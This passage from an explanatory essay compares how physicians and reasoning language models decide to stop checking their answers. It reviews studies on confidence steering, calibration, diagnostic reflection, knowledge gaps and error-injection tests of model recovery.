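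They first used a language model to find "answer proposals", sentences in which the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. About 87% of traces had only one distinct answer, but the average trace contained about eight proposals. Among traces with a single answer, the average was between 4.7 and 8.6 proposals, depending on the model. This is further evidence that most checks don't change the answer, although the single answer in a trace may be wrong. They also left out traces that hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

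After each proposal, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They used the high and low ratings to build a steering vector for confidence. To test the vector, they steered at a single token and measured the model's rating and the probability that its next word after a proposal would be a backtracking word such as "wait" or "but".

| Model | Rating, steered up | Rating, steered down | Backtracking, steered up | Backtracking, steered down |
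|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | +1.2 | −3.5 | −22 points | +36 points |
| Qwen3 | +1.0 | −3.3 | −22 points | +42 points |
| Distilled R1 | +0.9 | −5.2 | −34 points | +40 points |

Ratings rose less than they fell because many were already close to 9. Cheng and colleagues also built a vector from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. It changed backtracking about as strongly as the confidence vector did but had much less effect on the ratings, so the confidence vector doesn't only control stopping.

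The researchers tested the effects on stated confidence and backtracking separately, however, steering at different points in the text and choosing the best version of the vector for each test. They showed that the same kind of vector can change both, but they didn't steer a whole trace and then ask for a confidence rating. They also found that steered models tended to word their proposals more confidently.

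Without steering, the models' ratings only weakly predicted when they would stop, with a within-trace correlation of 0.22. In Olmo 3 and Qwen3, the internal confidence signal predicted stopping better than the rating did, even in traces that ended in a wrong answer, so those models may stop because they have become internally confident in a mistake. The distilled model showed no such correlation. Some traces also ended with a remark that the model had spent enough time on the problem, which is a reason to stop but not a sign of confidence.

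Steering towards confidence saved computation with little loss of average accuracy. When the researchers steered every token after a mid-trace proposal, the models wrote 1,323 fewer tokens on average and made two to six fewer proposals. At the steering strengths the researchers chose, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points.

Accuracy fell more when steering began at the start of the trace. Responses became 8.4–20% shorter, and average accuracy fell by 2.3 points for Olmo 3, 0.4 for Qwen3 and 1.2 for the distilled model. Only Olmo 3's loss was clearly more than chance. Its largest drop was on AIME 2026, from 80.8% to 75.8%, or six answers out of 120. Leaving the first 5,000 tokens unsteered recovered most of the lost accuracy, but responses were then only 3–10.4% shorter. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early steering makes a model overconfident at pivotal steps where it needs to backtrack.

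An appendix shows what the small average changes hide. The researchers selected wrong proposals on questions where the model had elsewhere proposed the right answer, and right proposals on questions where another attempt had ended in a wrong answer. They continued each proposal four times under each condition. The table adds up the results for the three models.

| Outcome | No steering | Steered towards confidence | Steered towards doubt |
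|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposal, right final answer | 121 of 744 (16.3%) | 97 of 744 (13.0%) | 136 of 744 (18.3%) |
| Right proposal, wrong final answer | 58 of 652 (8.9%) | 45 of 652 (6.9%) | 73 of 652 (11.2%) |

Steering towards confidence eliminated about a fifth of the corrections, but it also prevented about a fifth of the cases in which further reasoning spoiled a right answer, so the two effects largely offset each other in average accuracy. The share of wrong proposals that the model corrected fell from 16% to 11% for Olmo 3 and barely changed for Qwen3. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the samples are small and the four continuations of a proposal aren't independent. But the drop in corrections is in the direction a critic of suppression would expect, and a developer who looked only at net accuracy would miss it.

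### When a model sounds surer but isn't right more often

Cheng and colleagues' results raise the possibility that steering will increase a model's stated confidence without changing its accuracy. Two other studies make this more plausible. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), steering raised or lowered stated confidence almost in proportion to its strength when the model was only reporting confidence, not solving the problem. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) links a model's reported confidence more to its commitment to an answer than to whether the answer is right. If so, a method that makes a model commit sooner could also make it report too much confidence.

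Steering may also help least with confident errors, which matter most to a stopping rule. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) describes a method that pushes a model towards more confident internal states. In a small model, accuracy improved most on answers with low confidence. The researchers warn that the method can reinforce an error the model is already confident about.

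Inflated confidence would also cause harm outside the model. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes, other systems use a model's stated confidence to decide where to send its answers, so a confident error can get past the check meant to catch it. Suppose a hospital sends every answer below 80% confidence to a human reviewer, who catches all the errors among them. The model answers 1,000 questions and gets 810 right, both before and after steering.

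| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at 90% confidence (not reviewed) | 700 | 900 |
| Errors among them | 70 | 150 |
| Answers at 60% confidence (reviewed) | 300 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 120 | 40 |

In this invented case, steering moved 200 doubtful answers into the confident group. Accuracy on a benchmark would not change, but more than twice as many errors would reach patients. If steering had raised every answer's confidence by the same amount, the hospital could have fully compensated by raising its threshold. That wouldn't work here, because the doubtful answers now look the same as the other confident ones.

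Combining methods could make the problem worse. If a developer steers a model towards confidence and also blocks its words of doubt when it seems certain, the steering may make it seem certain more often. More of its checks would then be blocked, even though its answers are no more reliable.

Cheng and colleagues report accuracy after steering but not calibration. The closest measurements come from somewhat different interventions. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that blocking random phrases worsened both calibration and accuracy in all seven models tested. Blocking words can therefore damage calibration, but random phrases aren't words of doubt. The paper's recommended method blocks phrases associated with *higher* confidence, roughly the opposite of NoWait.

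*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) likewise improved calibration by weakening an internal direction associated with overconfidence. Moderate weakening usually worked best, and going further often brought no gain or made calibration worse. Those results cover only weakening such a direction, though it would not be surprising if strengthening one did harm.

The closest test of an effort setting is more reassuring about calibration. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested models on answerable and unanswerable questions about videos. Lowering Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning budget barely changed its calibration score (0.199 against 0.197), but it did change the kind of mistake the model made. Among the unanswerable questions it answered, the share where it invented something that wasn't in the video rose from 87% to 96%.

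Suppressing self-doubt may plausibly harm calibration, but there is only indirect evidence for and against this. A simple test would be to run a benchmark with and without suppression, ask for a confidence level with every answer, and compare calibration error and AUROC for each kind of question.

### Are models better placed than doctors?

Supporters of confidence-based stopping can reply that current reasoning models are often well calibrated, so their confidence is a better guide than a doctor's. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* found that the distilled model's confidence on TriviaQA almost matched its accuracy when that confidence was above 60%. The calibration advantage of reasoning models also grew with model size. Certainty was a useful guide in the blocking experiment by Huang and colleagues, too.

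Developers also have a practical advantage over doctors, because they can test a model on thousands of questions with known answers and learn a correction that converts its raw confidence into its observed accuracy. Doctors often never find out that a diagnosis was wrong, and Aiyer and colleagues point out that they may carry on as if they had been right.

This reply is strong for familiar questions that a developer can mark, but weaker for hard ones. On the non-mathematical questions in SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level problems, the reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* had AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.59. Their confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and correcting for average overconfidence wouldn't change that. The internists had much the same difficulty, although nobody has compared them with the models on the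 same cases.

Training can also make calibration worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and increased its overconfidence. The model's thinking mode was off during training, so the effect may differ in size in a reasoning model. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* found that models trained with such rewards tend to state the same few confidence levels for right and wrong answers. However, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that teaching models to use a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

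The choice of confidence signal matters too. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that take both images and text. Without reasoning, the probability of the answer's tokens was the best-calibrated signal in 13 of 16 settings. With reasoning, agreement between several independent attempts was best in 13 of 16, and the token probabilities had usually become less reliable. This is a problem for certainty-guided blocking, which relies on those probabilities. Agreement would be a better signal in those models, but running several attempts could use up the computation that suppression saves.

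Users usually can't look up how well calibrated a commercial model is. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* surveyed the technical reports for major models released after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration measures in any of them. A company that wants to use a model's confidence to decide when the model should stop checking its work has to measure calibration itself, on its own kinds of questions and with self-doubt suppressed.

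## When a second look helps and when it does harm

If doctors and models sometimes stop too soon, an obvious remedy is to make them look again. Medical researchers have tested this in several experiments, and the results ranged from nearly doubling accuracy to slightly reducing it.

### Four experiments on reconsidering a diagnosis

Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, gave 186 students four written cases each. A control group wrote down the first diagnosis that came to mind. Two other groups did the same and then reflected. They listed the findings for and against their diagnosis, proposed alternatives, listed the findings for and against each of those, ranked all the diagnoses and chose a final one. One group had to propose two alternatives and the other six.

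The control group got 47% of cases right, and the two reflecting groups finished at 42% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. The students who reflected kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. When they changed it, they went from wrong to right 30 times and from right to wrong 40 times. That gap could also be due to chance, so a change was about as likely to do harm as good.

The reflecting students included the correct diagnosis in their lists in at least 70% of cases. A longer list is more likely to include it, but the students often failed to recognise it as correct after writing it down. Lambe and colleagues suggest that novices may already reason slowly and deliberately, so a student's "first impression" may have involved much of the reflection that the exercise was meant to add.

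Bass, Geddes and colleagues (2013), in *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, got a very different result. Nine kidney specialists with over ten years' experience and six residents in the field gave a first diagnosis and then worked through a guided, structured analysis. The specialists' accuracy rose from 31.1% to 65.6% and the residents' from 40% to 70%. They changed 35% of their diagnoses, and 96% of those changes corrected a wrong diagnosis.

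Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015), in *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, let 47 residents choose which of their diagnoses to revise. The residents worked quickly through 16 cases, spending an average of 97 seconds on each, and then went through them again at an average of 17 seconds each. They revised only 60 of 745 diagnoses. Sixteen became fully correct and three stopped being correct, which raised the average score from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2. The revised diagnoses had been less accurate than the ones left alone, so the residents had some sense of where they had gone wrong. But 420 of the 436 diagnoses that were initially wrong or partly wrong were still not fully correct at the end.

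In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues (2020) tested 167 physicians who had just sat the Swiss specialist exam in internal medicine. The physicians diagnosed eight hard cases as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy, and gave each case a second look that took just under two minutes on average. Their score rose from 0.22 to 0.26 out of 1.

| Study | Participants | Kind of review | New information? | Score before | Score after |
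|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambe and colleagues | Students | Structured, with alternatives | No | 45–49% | 41–42% |
| Bass and colleagues | Specialists and residents | Structured | Yes | 31% and 40% | 66% and 70% |
| Monteiro and colleagues | Residents | Free, by choice | No | 60% | 61% |
| *Think Twice* | Residents and practising physicians | Four kinds, from free to structured | No | 22% | 26% |

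The scores aren't comparable across rows, because the cases differed and the last two studies gave partial credit.

### Why the results differ

The large gain among the kidney specialists and residents most likely came from new information. They made their first diagnosis from the patient's main complaint and background, and only then received the rest of the case. Bass and colleagues had no control group that received the extra findings without the instructions on how to reason, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the analysis.

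Expertise may also matter, at least at low levels. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes an experiment in which conscious deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases but medical students less accurate. In the kidney study, however, specialists gained about as much as the less experienced residents.

Evidence that structure makes a second look more useful is limited. *Think Twice* randomly assigned physicians to return to a case without instructions, or to list the evidence for their diagnosis, against it, or both. Physicians without instructions gained 2 points and the groups given instructions gained 4 to 7, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The paper cites earlier studies in which doctors also analysed alternative diagnoses, spent five to seven minutes on a case and improved by 40% or more. Students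 in Lambe and colleagues' trial followed much the same procedure and didn't improve, so the procedure can't be enough by itself.

The difficulty of the cases affects the result through simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers that a second look corrects, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × h.

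In Monteiro and colleagues' study, residents' first diagnoses were right 41% of the time (*a*). On a second look, they corrected 3.7% of their wrong diagnoses (*c*) and spoiled 1% of their right ones (*h*), which raised their accuracy by 1.7 points. At the same rates of correction and spoiling, a second look at easier cases, with 90% of first diagnoses right, would have lowered their accuracy by half a point. These rates are rough, since *h* rests on three spoiled diagnoses, and they would probably change with the cases. But when more first answers are right, a second look has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct.

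Checks on easy questions can still be useful. If a model almost never changes a right answer to a wrong one, even rare corrections improve its accuracy overall. That could be why Yan and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model became less accurate on its easiest mathematics questions when they steered it against reflection.

### Why correct diagnoses were faster

Other researchers have questioned whether haste causes diagnostic errors. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) timed 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States as they diagnosed eight written cases. They had hoped to compare ordinary errors with errors caused by availability bias, the tendency to choose a diagnosis because a recent case brings it to mind. Their attempt to induce the bias failed, so they compared all correct diagnoses with all incorrect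 ones. Correct diagnoses took an average of 115 seconds and incorrect ones 129.

In earlier studies, the faster doctors might simply have been the better ones. Staal and colleagues ruled that out by comparing each resident's correct diagnoses with their incorrect ones. But each resident still finds some cases easier than others, and easier cases are both quicker to diagnose and more likely to be diagnosed correctly.

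Suppose a resident spends 100 seconds on each of ten easy cases and gets eight right, then spends 140 seconds on each of ten hard cases and gets four right. The 12 correct diagnoses take an average of 113 seconds and the eight incorrect ones 130. That is close to the gap in the experiment, although speed has no effect on accuracy in this example. The resident might get even fewer hard cases right by rushing them.

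Staal and colleagues doubt that this explanation accounts for the whole difference, because the residents were poor judges of their own performance. Their main evidence is that a resident's average confidence was almost unrelated to that resident's average accuracy. But this explanation depends on whether residents could tell their own easy cases from their hard ones, and to some extent they could. They were about 12 points more confident (on a scale of 100) in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones, and they rated the cases they got right as less complex.

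*Think Twice* found the opposite correlation. Physicians who took longer over their first diagnoses tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.23), perhaps because the more careful physicians were also more capable. To test whether speed itself matters, researchers have to control how fast physicians are told to work. Monteiro and colleagues cite a series of experiments that did this, and residents told to be slow and cautious were no more accurate than those told to be quick. Those experiments are better evidence than the 14-second gap that haste is not to blame for errors.

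### Errors from missing knowledge

If slowing down doesn't help much, the errors may have another source. *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (Norman, Monteiro and colleagues, 2016) concludes that teaching doctors to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. On this account, many errors that look like carelessness come from gaps in what the doctor knows.

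This seems to contradict Graber and colleagues' review of 100 diagnostic errors, which rarely blamed inadequate knowledge. But a reviewer can more easily see what went wrong in a doctor's reasoning than why. In one type of case from that review, a doctor diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because of a high white-cell count that was actually caused by a bone-marrow disorder. The reviewers classed this as giving a finding too much weight. A doctor who didn't know that the disorder can cause a high count would have made the same mistake, and reconsidering would not have fixed it.

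Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, tested the idea on 62 residents. The residents first judged whether a suggested diagnosis, such as inflammatory bowel disease, was plausible for a set of cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled diseases they had just seen but had a different cause, such as coeliac disease. Finally, they took a rapid test of which findings belonged to which diseases. The researchers split the residents into a higher-knowledge and a lower-knowledge half based on their answers about findings that distinguish similar diseases.

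| | Lower knowledge | Higher knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Misled by a disease they had just seen (out of 4 cases) | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Same kind of mistake without having just seen the disease (out of 4 cases) | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Time per case after seeing a similar disease | 79.2 seconds | 79.7 seconds |

The two groups took the same time, but the lower-knowledge residents made almost three times as many mistakes that matched the earlier disease. Both groups slowed down slightly on those cases, as if on guard, but only the residents with more knowledge seem to have benefited.

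The study only observed differences in the residents' knowledge, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. The residents also took the knowledge test after making their diagnoses, which could have influenced their scores. However, in an earlier randomised experiment by the same research group, extra teaching about the diseases made doctors less susceptible to the bias. This makes it more plausible that knowledge reduces the bias.

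Checking an answer can help a model use knowledge it has but failed to apply, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. A model that gets 9 × 250 wrong while calculating a drug dose can correct the mistake by multiplying again. If it never learned that kidney failure calls for a lower dose of that drug, its answer can still be dangerous no matter how many times it repeats the calculation.

### Longer reasoning about facts a model doesn't know

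Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, found the same limit in models. They made 14 reasoning models think for longer about factual questions without letting them look anything up. For most models, accuracy did not consistently improve, and some models became more willing to guess. When gpt-oss-20b answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, at a higher effort setting, 95% of its new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at a lower one. In one trace, the model first suggested that an event was "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became fairly sure of the date, which was wrong.

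They explain the limit with a result from information theory. If A is the right answer, M the trained model and R its response, then

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M),

where I(X; Y) measures how much knowing Y reveals about X. Reasoning can only rework what is already in the model and the question. If a person's birthday never appeared in training and nothing in the question hints at it, the right-hand side is zero, and the model can do no better than a one-in-365 guess however long it thinks.

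A mathematics problem is different because the question normally contains everything needed to solve it. More reasoning can also help when the model can look things up. On a set of difficult research questions, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8% when it had a search tool. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens did not change its accuracy. The kidney specialists also received new findings before they reconsidered.

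In medicine, forced reflection can create errors. *MedFact* (2025) tested models on finding mistakes in Chinese medical texts. Adding "Wait" to prolong their reasoning did not improve their performance and led them to report mistakes that weren't there. *m1* (2025) describes a medical model that reached the right answer with concise reasoning. When forced to continue, it introduced incorrect anatomy and changed to a wrong answer.

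### First guesses that trigger unnecessary doubt

Some of a model's doubt may have little to do with the quality of its reasoning. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) argues that a model forms a rough guess as soon as it reads a question, and keeps reflecting if careful reasoning then leads to a different answer. When asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 tended to guess two. It then correctly counted three but kept doubting the count.

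Dang and colleagues estimated the guess by having the model answer 64 times without reasoning, then measured how far those answers were from its final one. They tested three models on letter counting, logic puzzles and competition mathematics. In the results they highlight, questions with larger mismatches led to 21–43% longer reasoning. Most of the extra text came after the first answer, and the length of the reasoning before it was similar whether the mismatch was large or small. This suggests that the difficulty of the questions, which could produce both worse guesses and longer reasoning, doesn't alone explain the result.

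Two interventions on a distilled 14-billion-parameter model support a causal link. When the researchers deleted the question from the model's context as soon as the model reached an answer, it wrote 31–54% less after that point. Accuracy fell by about half a point on letter counting. It rose on the harder tasks, mainly because the model was less likely to get stuck repeating itself, but the rise on AIME 2024 was only one problem out of 30.

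To change the model's first guess, they also trained it on statements that gave the answers to particular letter-counting questions. They trained the control models on statements about other questions.

| What the model learned | Average length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to the test questions | 455 tokens (control: 356) | 83.4% (control: 89.5%) |
| Right answers to the test questions | 412 tokens (control: 601) | 76.6% (control: 67.0%) |

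The medical students' first impressions mostly survived the review, but a model's first guess can make it question a better answer. On AIME 2024, the guesses were almost never right, so a conflict with the guess was little reason to doubt the reasoning. Such a conflict would be a useful warning on questions where the guess is more reliable than the reasoning.

The finding supports suppression in principle, but current methods don't seem to target this kind of doubt. SEAL, which steers a model away from checks and changes of approach, shortened the reasoning on letter counting and raised accuracy from 73.4% to 77.4%. But after steering, the reasoning was 38.5% longer on questions with a large mismatch, up from 31.5% before.

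### Why longer answers are less often right

A March 2026 finding seems to make a stronger case for brevity. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer each problem in a competition mathematics set 128 times. Longer answers were right less often, even among answers to the same problem. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) similarly found that longer reasoning and more reviewing of earlier steps were both associated with lower accuracy across ten reasoning models.

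Comparing answers to the same problem rules out the problem's difficulty as an explanation, much as Staal and colleagues ruled out differences between doctors. It doesn't rule out what happens within each attempt. An attempt that starts with a mistake is likely to be longer, because the model tries to recover, and is also more likely to fail.

Wang and colleagues' own evidence points to this explanation. They had the model continue from the opening part of wrong answers. For most of these answers, continuing from the first 20% made success considerably less likely than starting afresh. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, the share of steps in abandoned attempts predicted failure better than length or reviewing did. Deleting those attempts from the trace improved accuracy, so a failed attempt can also harm the reasoning that follows it.

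Doubt can be useful even when longer answers are less accurate. In an invented example, a model attempts the same problem 100 times. It starts well in 70 attempts, writes 3,000 tokens and is right in 63 of them. It starts badly in the other 30, doubts itself, writes 6,000 tokens and is right in six. The long answers are right 20% of the time, compared with 90% for the short ones, and account for 24 of the 31 failures. If a developer blocks the doubt, every attempt takes 3,000 tokens, but only three of the bad starts lead to a right answer, so failures rise from 31 to 34.

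Some long answers fail because of a check. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a model had to count the positive perfect squares below 2,023 that are divisible by 5. It correctly found eight. It then checked this by listing squares, but left out the condition about 5 and answered 44.

As a remedy, they propose training models to abandon a poor attempt and start again. After this training, models restarted in over 30% of responses, up from 0.5%, and accuracy improved more than with standard reinforcement learning using the same amount of computation. A restart is an extreme change of approach, so this result is a reason not to suppress changes of approach along with repetitive checks. Researchers can measure the effect of doubt after a bad start through error injection, which involves planting the same mistake in a trace and comparing how often the model recovers with and without suppression.

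## Testing whether a model still recovers from its own errors

Error injection measures how often a model recovers from a mistake. Researchers take a trace that reached the right answer, cut it at a set point and add an error there. The same model then continues from the altered text, several times over because its output varies from run to run. The recovery rate is

recovery rate = continuations that reach the right answer ÷ all continuations.

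Suppose a model working on the dosing problem has correctly listed the doses by day. A researcher cuts the trace there and adds an error, "That makes 8." If six of eight continuations still end in the correct answer, 2,250 mg, the recovery rate is 75%. The researcher uses a trace that originally succeeded because it shows that the model could solve the problem without the error.

An ordinary benchmark tests recovery only when the model happens to make a mistake. If *e* is the share of questions on which it makes a mistake that would spoil the answer, and *r* is its recovery rate, then

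accuracy = 1 − e × (1 − r).

Suppose the error rate *e* is 4% and suppression cuts the recovery rate *r* from 75% to 25%. Accuracy falls only from 99% to 97%, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise. If every trace contains an error, *e* is in effect 100%, and the same drop in *r* lowers accuracy from 75% to 25%.

### Seven interventions on nine models

The largest study of this kind is *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026). It tested nine open reasoning models on 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. Every model had already solved all of these problems. The researchers altered each reasoning trace in seven ways.

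| Kind of intervention | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Harmless | Added a correct step by another model, or paraphrased the whole trace so far |
| Noise | Inserted random characters, or a paragraph from Wikipedia |
| Misleading | Added a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact, or the start of an unrelated train of thought |

They intervened at five positions, from 10% to 90% of the way through the trace, and sampled eight continuations each time, about 2.9 million in total. A model passed a problem if at least five of the eight continuations were right.

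Most models passed almost every time, whatever the intervention. Early interventions did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model did worst. The researchers also planted up to five wrong steps in the logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B was right 99.8% of the time after one wrong step and 99.1% after five. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 84.9% for a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, and from 63.4% to 45.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

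To measure doubt, the researchers had a language model read the 20 sentences after each intervention and mark those that pointed out an error or irrelevant material in the earlier reasoning. In undisturbed traces, it marked 15.3% of sentences. This share rose sharply after noise and misleading text, then returned to normal within about five sentences. In one trace, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by nine. The reasoning model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the equation in the problem.

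Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The share of doubtful sentences was 0.068 in the paraphrased text and 0.076 in what the model wrote next, so the model continued in the more assertive style it had just read. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than the other six interventions, although scores stayed high.

In the paraphrased traces, three models wrote about 60% less than in their original traces, four wrote 22–44% less, and the remaining two wrote more than three times as much. One of those two, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, also wrote about five times as much after a single correct step from another model, so its figures are weak evidence about the effect of paraphrasing in particular.

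### Did the loss of doubt cause the loss of accuracy?

Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is an important mechanism of recovery, and that paraphrasing lowers accuracy because it suppresses doubt. But paraphrasing changed much more than doubt, so the drop in accuracy may have other causes. If they are right, any method that blocks or steers away words of doubt could also make models worse at recovering from errors.

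The paraphrase intervention replaced the entire trace up to the cut with text from a non-reasoning model, whereas the other interventions altered only the last step. A simple classifier could use the reasoning model's activations to tell paraphrased from original text with up to 99.6% accuracy, so the unfamiliar style may have hurt the model's performance. The paraphrases may also have lost some details. GPT-5.1 judged the paraphrase equivalent to the original in 98% of science traces, 93% of mathematics traces and 92% of logic traces, and the few faulty paraphrases could explain part of a small drop in accuracy.

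An earlier experiment makes the explanation from style more plausible. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the first 100 tokens of solutions to GSM8K problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, recovered 66.4% of the time when it had written the opening itself and 24% when another model had. It often failed to start its usual self-questioning after text in a different style. DeepSeek-R1 recovered at similar rates in the two cases (89.3% and 87%), so models differ in how much they depend on familiar wording.

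The measure of doubt is also a problem because it counted any sentence that pointed to a fault in the earlier reasoning, and a model that notices a planted error will usually write such a sentence. Doubt would therefore rise along with recovery even if expressing it didn't help the model recover. But doubt was only slightly higher in traces that reached the right answer.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on the logic problems in which von Recum and colleagues tried to restore doubt by adding "Wait" straight after each intervention. If missing doubt caused the failures, this should have helped most after a paraphrase. It raised the pass rate by 3 points when the paraphrase came early in the trace and by 0.2 points when it came late, but it helped about as much after a Wikipedia paragraph, where doubt was already high. After a planted wrong step, it added less than one point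 at any position, probably because most models already recovered. The largest gain, 20.5 points, came when the intervention was the start of an unrelated train of thought, inserted early in the trace.

These results are consistent with doubt modestly helping models recover from errors, but they can't establish that it does. A better experiment would paraphrase each trace twice, once keeping the expressions of doubt and once removing them, and compare the recovery rates.

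### Lower recovery rates in other designs

Other researchers have found much worse recovery, partly because they used harder problems or weaker models and partly because they measured it differently.

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied the start of the reasoning trace. In one experiment, they took a correct solution to a competition problem, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. They gave this to the model as the first step of its reasoning, followed by the word "Alternatively". For comparison, they used the same text with the correct number.

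In a second experiment, they used real mistakes. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model wrote flawed openings to competition problems, and the researchers kept only those that neither that model nor a 14-billion-parameter one recovered from. They gave the remaining 53 questions to eight models, each question both with and without its flawed opening.

*Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (Amjith, Dusad and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4o-mini wrote one flawed step for each of 100 mathematics problems. For example, one step gave the interior angle of a regular polygon as 180n ÷ (n − 2) instead of 180(n − 2) ÷ n.

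| Study and model | Planted error | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | Slip in the model's first 100 tokens | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| Silver and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | Same | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Silver and colleagues, Command R7B | Same | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, distilled 7B | Wrong number in a finished solution | 94.8% | 28.5% |
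| Liao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Same | 71.4% | 37.0% |
| Amjith and colleagues, Qwen3-4B before training | One flawed step | 31% | 20% |
| Amjith and colleagues, Qwen3-4B after training | Same | 41% | 19% |

Part of the drop from 94.8% to 28.5% reflects the loss of a strong hint, because the higher figure comes from traces that already contained the right answer. On the 53 questions with real flawed openings, Liao and colleagues compared each model with its own performance on the question alone. Seven of the eight models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points, or about two to six questions, while the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing. Even the best model solved these problems less than half the time, so the losses aren't comparable with von Recum and colleagues' near-perfect scores.

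Both groups found signs that a model can become more accurate without getting better at recovering from errors. Two of the models that Liao and colleagues tested were further-trained versions of the same distilled 32-billion-parameter model. They did much better than the original on the plain questions, but the flawed opening lowered their scores by 9.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 3.7 for the original. Amjith and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's ordinary accuracy by ten points, with no sign of a gain on the flawed problems. They also trained a version on a mixture of clean and flawed openings, which also scored 41% on clean problems and reached 24% on flawed ones. With only 100 problems, each of these figures has a standard error of four or five points, so the ranking of the versions on flawed problems could easily be chance.

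### Recovery without any visible doubt

A model can also reach the right answer by ignoring the planted error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) separates three outcomes. In "silent bypass", the model continues as if the error weren't there. In "self-correction", it points out the error and fixes it. In "error propagation", it follows the error to a wrong answer. The recovery rate combines the first two, but suppressing self-doubt should mainly reduce self-correction.

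The researchers altered one step of a correct solution a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The tasks came from GSM8K, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table compares Gemma-2-9B, which isn't a reasoning model, with a distilled 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and task | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
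|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma, MMLU | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma, BIG-Bench Hard | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Distilled R1, GSM8K | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| Distilled R1, MMLU | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| Distilled R1, BIG-Bench Hard | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

On GSM8K, both models nearly always recovered from errors, usually without openly correcting them. A developer who tested a suppression method on those problems might find the recovery rate unchanged because recovery there didn't depend on doubt. That result would be weak evidence about how the method affects recovery on harder problems. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in Gemma's solutions to a harder set of arithmetic problems, errors propagated 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K.

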